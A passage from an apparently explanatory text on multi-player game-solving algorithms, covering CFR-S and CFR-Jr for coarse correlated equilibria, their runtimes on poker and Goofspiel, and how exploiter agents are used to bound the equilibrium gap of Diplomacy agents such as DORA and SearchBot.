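Poker programs look more than one move ahead, and many use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at every decision point of a game tree. Learning separately at each state fails in stochastic games because a player can reach the same state in several ways, so the right weight for each regret depends on the policy the player might have used. In a game tree, a player always reaches a given decision point by the same sequence of their own actions, so the weight depends only on chance and the other players. CFR multiplies each regret by this weight, so low regret at every decision point implies low regret overall.

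In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so standard CFR stores only those averages. In other games, storing only the averages discards the correlation between players, as it did for the two drivers who took turns at the crossing. *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure when players used ordinary regret matching on a variation of Shapley's game.

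Celli and colleagues propose two fixes. In the first, CFR-S, every player draws a complete plan from their current strategy in each round, and the algorithm records the joint plan. The frequencies of the recorded plans converge to the set of CCEs, but the random draws make convergence slow.

CFR-Jr avoids the draws by rewriting each strategy as a short mixture of complete plans. Suppose a player bets with probability 0.7 on a high card and 0.4 on a low one, and play then ends. The algorithm starts with the plan that can take the most probability, "bet high, pass low", and gives it 0.6. It then gives 0.3 to "pass high, bet low" and the last 0.1 to "bet on both". Each step uses up the remaining probability of at least one end of the game tree, so there are never more plans in the mixture than ends. With 100 cards there would be $2^{100}$ possible plans, but the mixture would need at most 200.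 CFR-Jr then combines the players' mixtures within each round and averages over rounds, which preserves the correlation.

The times below are for reaching a CCE gap of at most 0.5% of the payoff range. Column generation, an earlier method based on linear programming, searches for an exact CCE instead.

| Three-player game | Decision points | CFR-S | CFR-Jr | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
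| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 72 | 9 h 15 min | 13 s | 3 h 47 min |
| Kuhn poker, 10 cards | 120 | over 24 h | 73 s | over 24 h |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks | 1,200 | over 24 h | about 6 h | over 24 h |
| Random game | 24,542 | 4 h 28 min | 15 min | over 24 h |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 98,508 | over 24 h | 1 h 50 min | over 24 h |

CFR-Jr was not always faster than CFR-S. In a two-player version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, CFR-S reached a gap of 0.05% in 4 hours 17 minutes, while CFR-Jr had not reached it after 24 hours. These games are small compared with Diplomacy, and both methods still need the entire game tree.

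The result is a CCE, not a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter. Garrido-Merchán notes that no-regret self-play is often said to reach the stricter one. CFR-Jr also doesn't guarantee a CCE with a high total payoff. Celli and colleagues prove that, with three or more players, or with two players and chance moves, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within any polynomial factor of the best total payoff unless P equals NP. In their tests, CFR-Jr usually reached at least 90% of the best total, but it reached only 73% in one version of Goofspiel.

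### Measuring the gap in a large game

In a game like Kuhn poker, a computer can find the exact best response and hence the exact CCE gap. In larger games, researchers train an exploiter, a learner that plays against the fixed plan and tries to earn as much as possible. For any policy $\pi_i'$ that the exploiter finds,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\sigma)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\big].$$

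Apart from sampling error, a large gain therefore proves that the gap is large, but a weak exploiter may gain little even when the gap is large.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained three exploiters against the same two-player version of DORA, where 50% would be an even score:

| Exploiter | Score against DORA | Proven average gain |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's own method, retraining only the value network | 65.7% | 15.7 points |
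| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 27.0 points |
| DORA's own method, retraining both networks | 90.5% | 40.5 points |

Testing DORA against only the first exploiter would have made it seem far closer to equilibrium than it was. The strongest exploiter won nine out of ten games against DORA, which beats top human players, so strength against people is poor evidence that an agent is close to equilibrium.

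The evidence on SearchBot is harder to interpret. Two leading Diplomacy players each tried to beat six copies of it and together averaged 5.7% over 35 games, compared with 22.5% against the blueprint. This shows only that these two players found no profitable strategy in 35 games, although Gray and colleagues describe SearchBot as unexploitable by expert humans. SearchBot was too slow to train an exploiter against, so the researchers trained a fast network to imitate it and trained the exploiter against that. The exploiter scored at least 42% against the imitation, nearly three times an equal share. The researchers expect SearchBot itself to be much harder to exploit, which is plausible because the imitation plays worse, but this test does not establish how exploitable SearchBot is.

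Published gaps are also calculated differently. Marris and colleagues add up the players' gains, Gray and colleagues average them, and the usual definition of an ε-CCE uses the largest. If one of seven players could gain 0.28 and the others nothing, the sum, average and maximum would be 0.28, 0.04 and 0.28. If each of the seven could gain 0.04, they would be 0.28, 0.04 and 0.04.

An upper bound on the gap has to cover every policy a deviating player might use. An exact best response gives such a bound, and so does a regret bound that holds against all policies. SearchBot's regrets cover only the candidate actions on its list for the current turn, so they don't bound what a player could gain in the full game.
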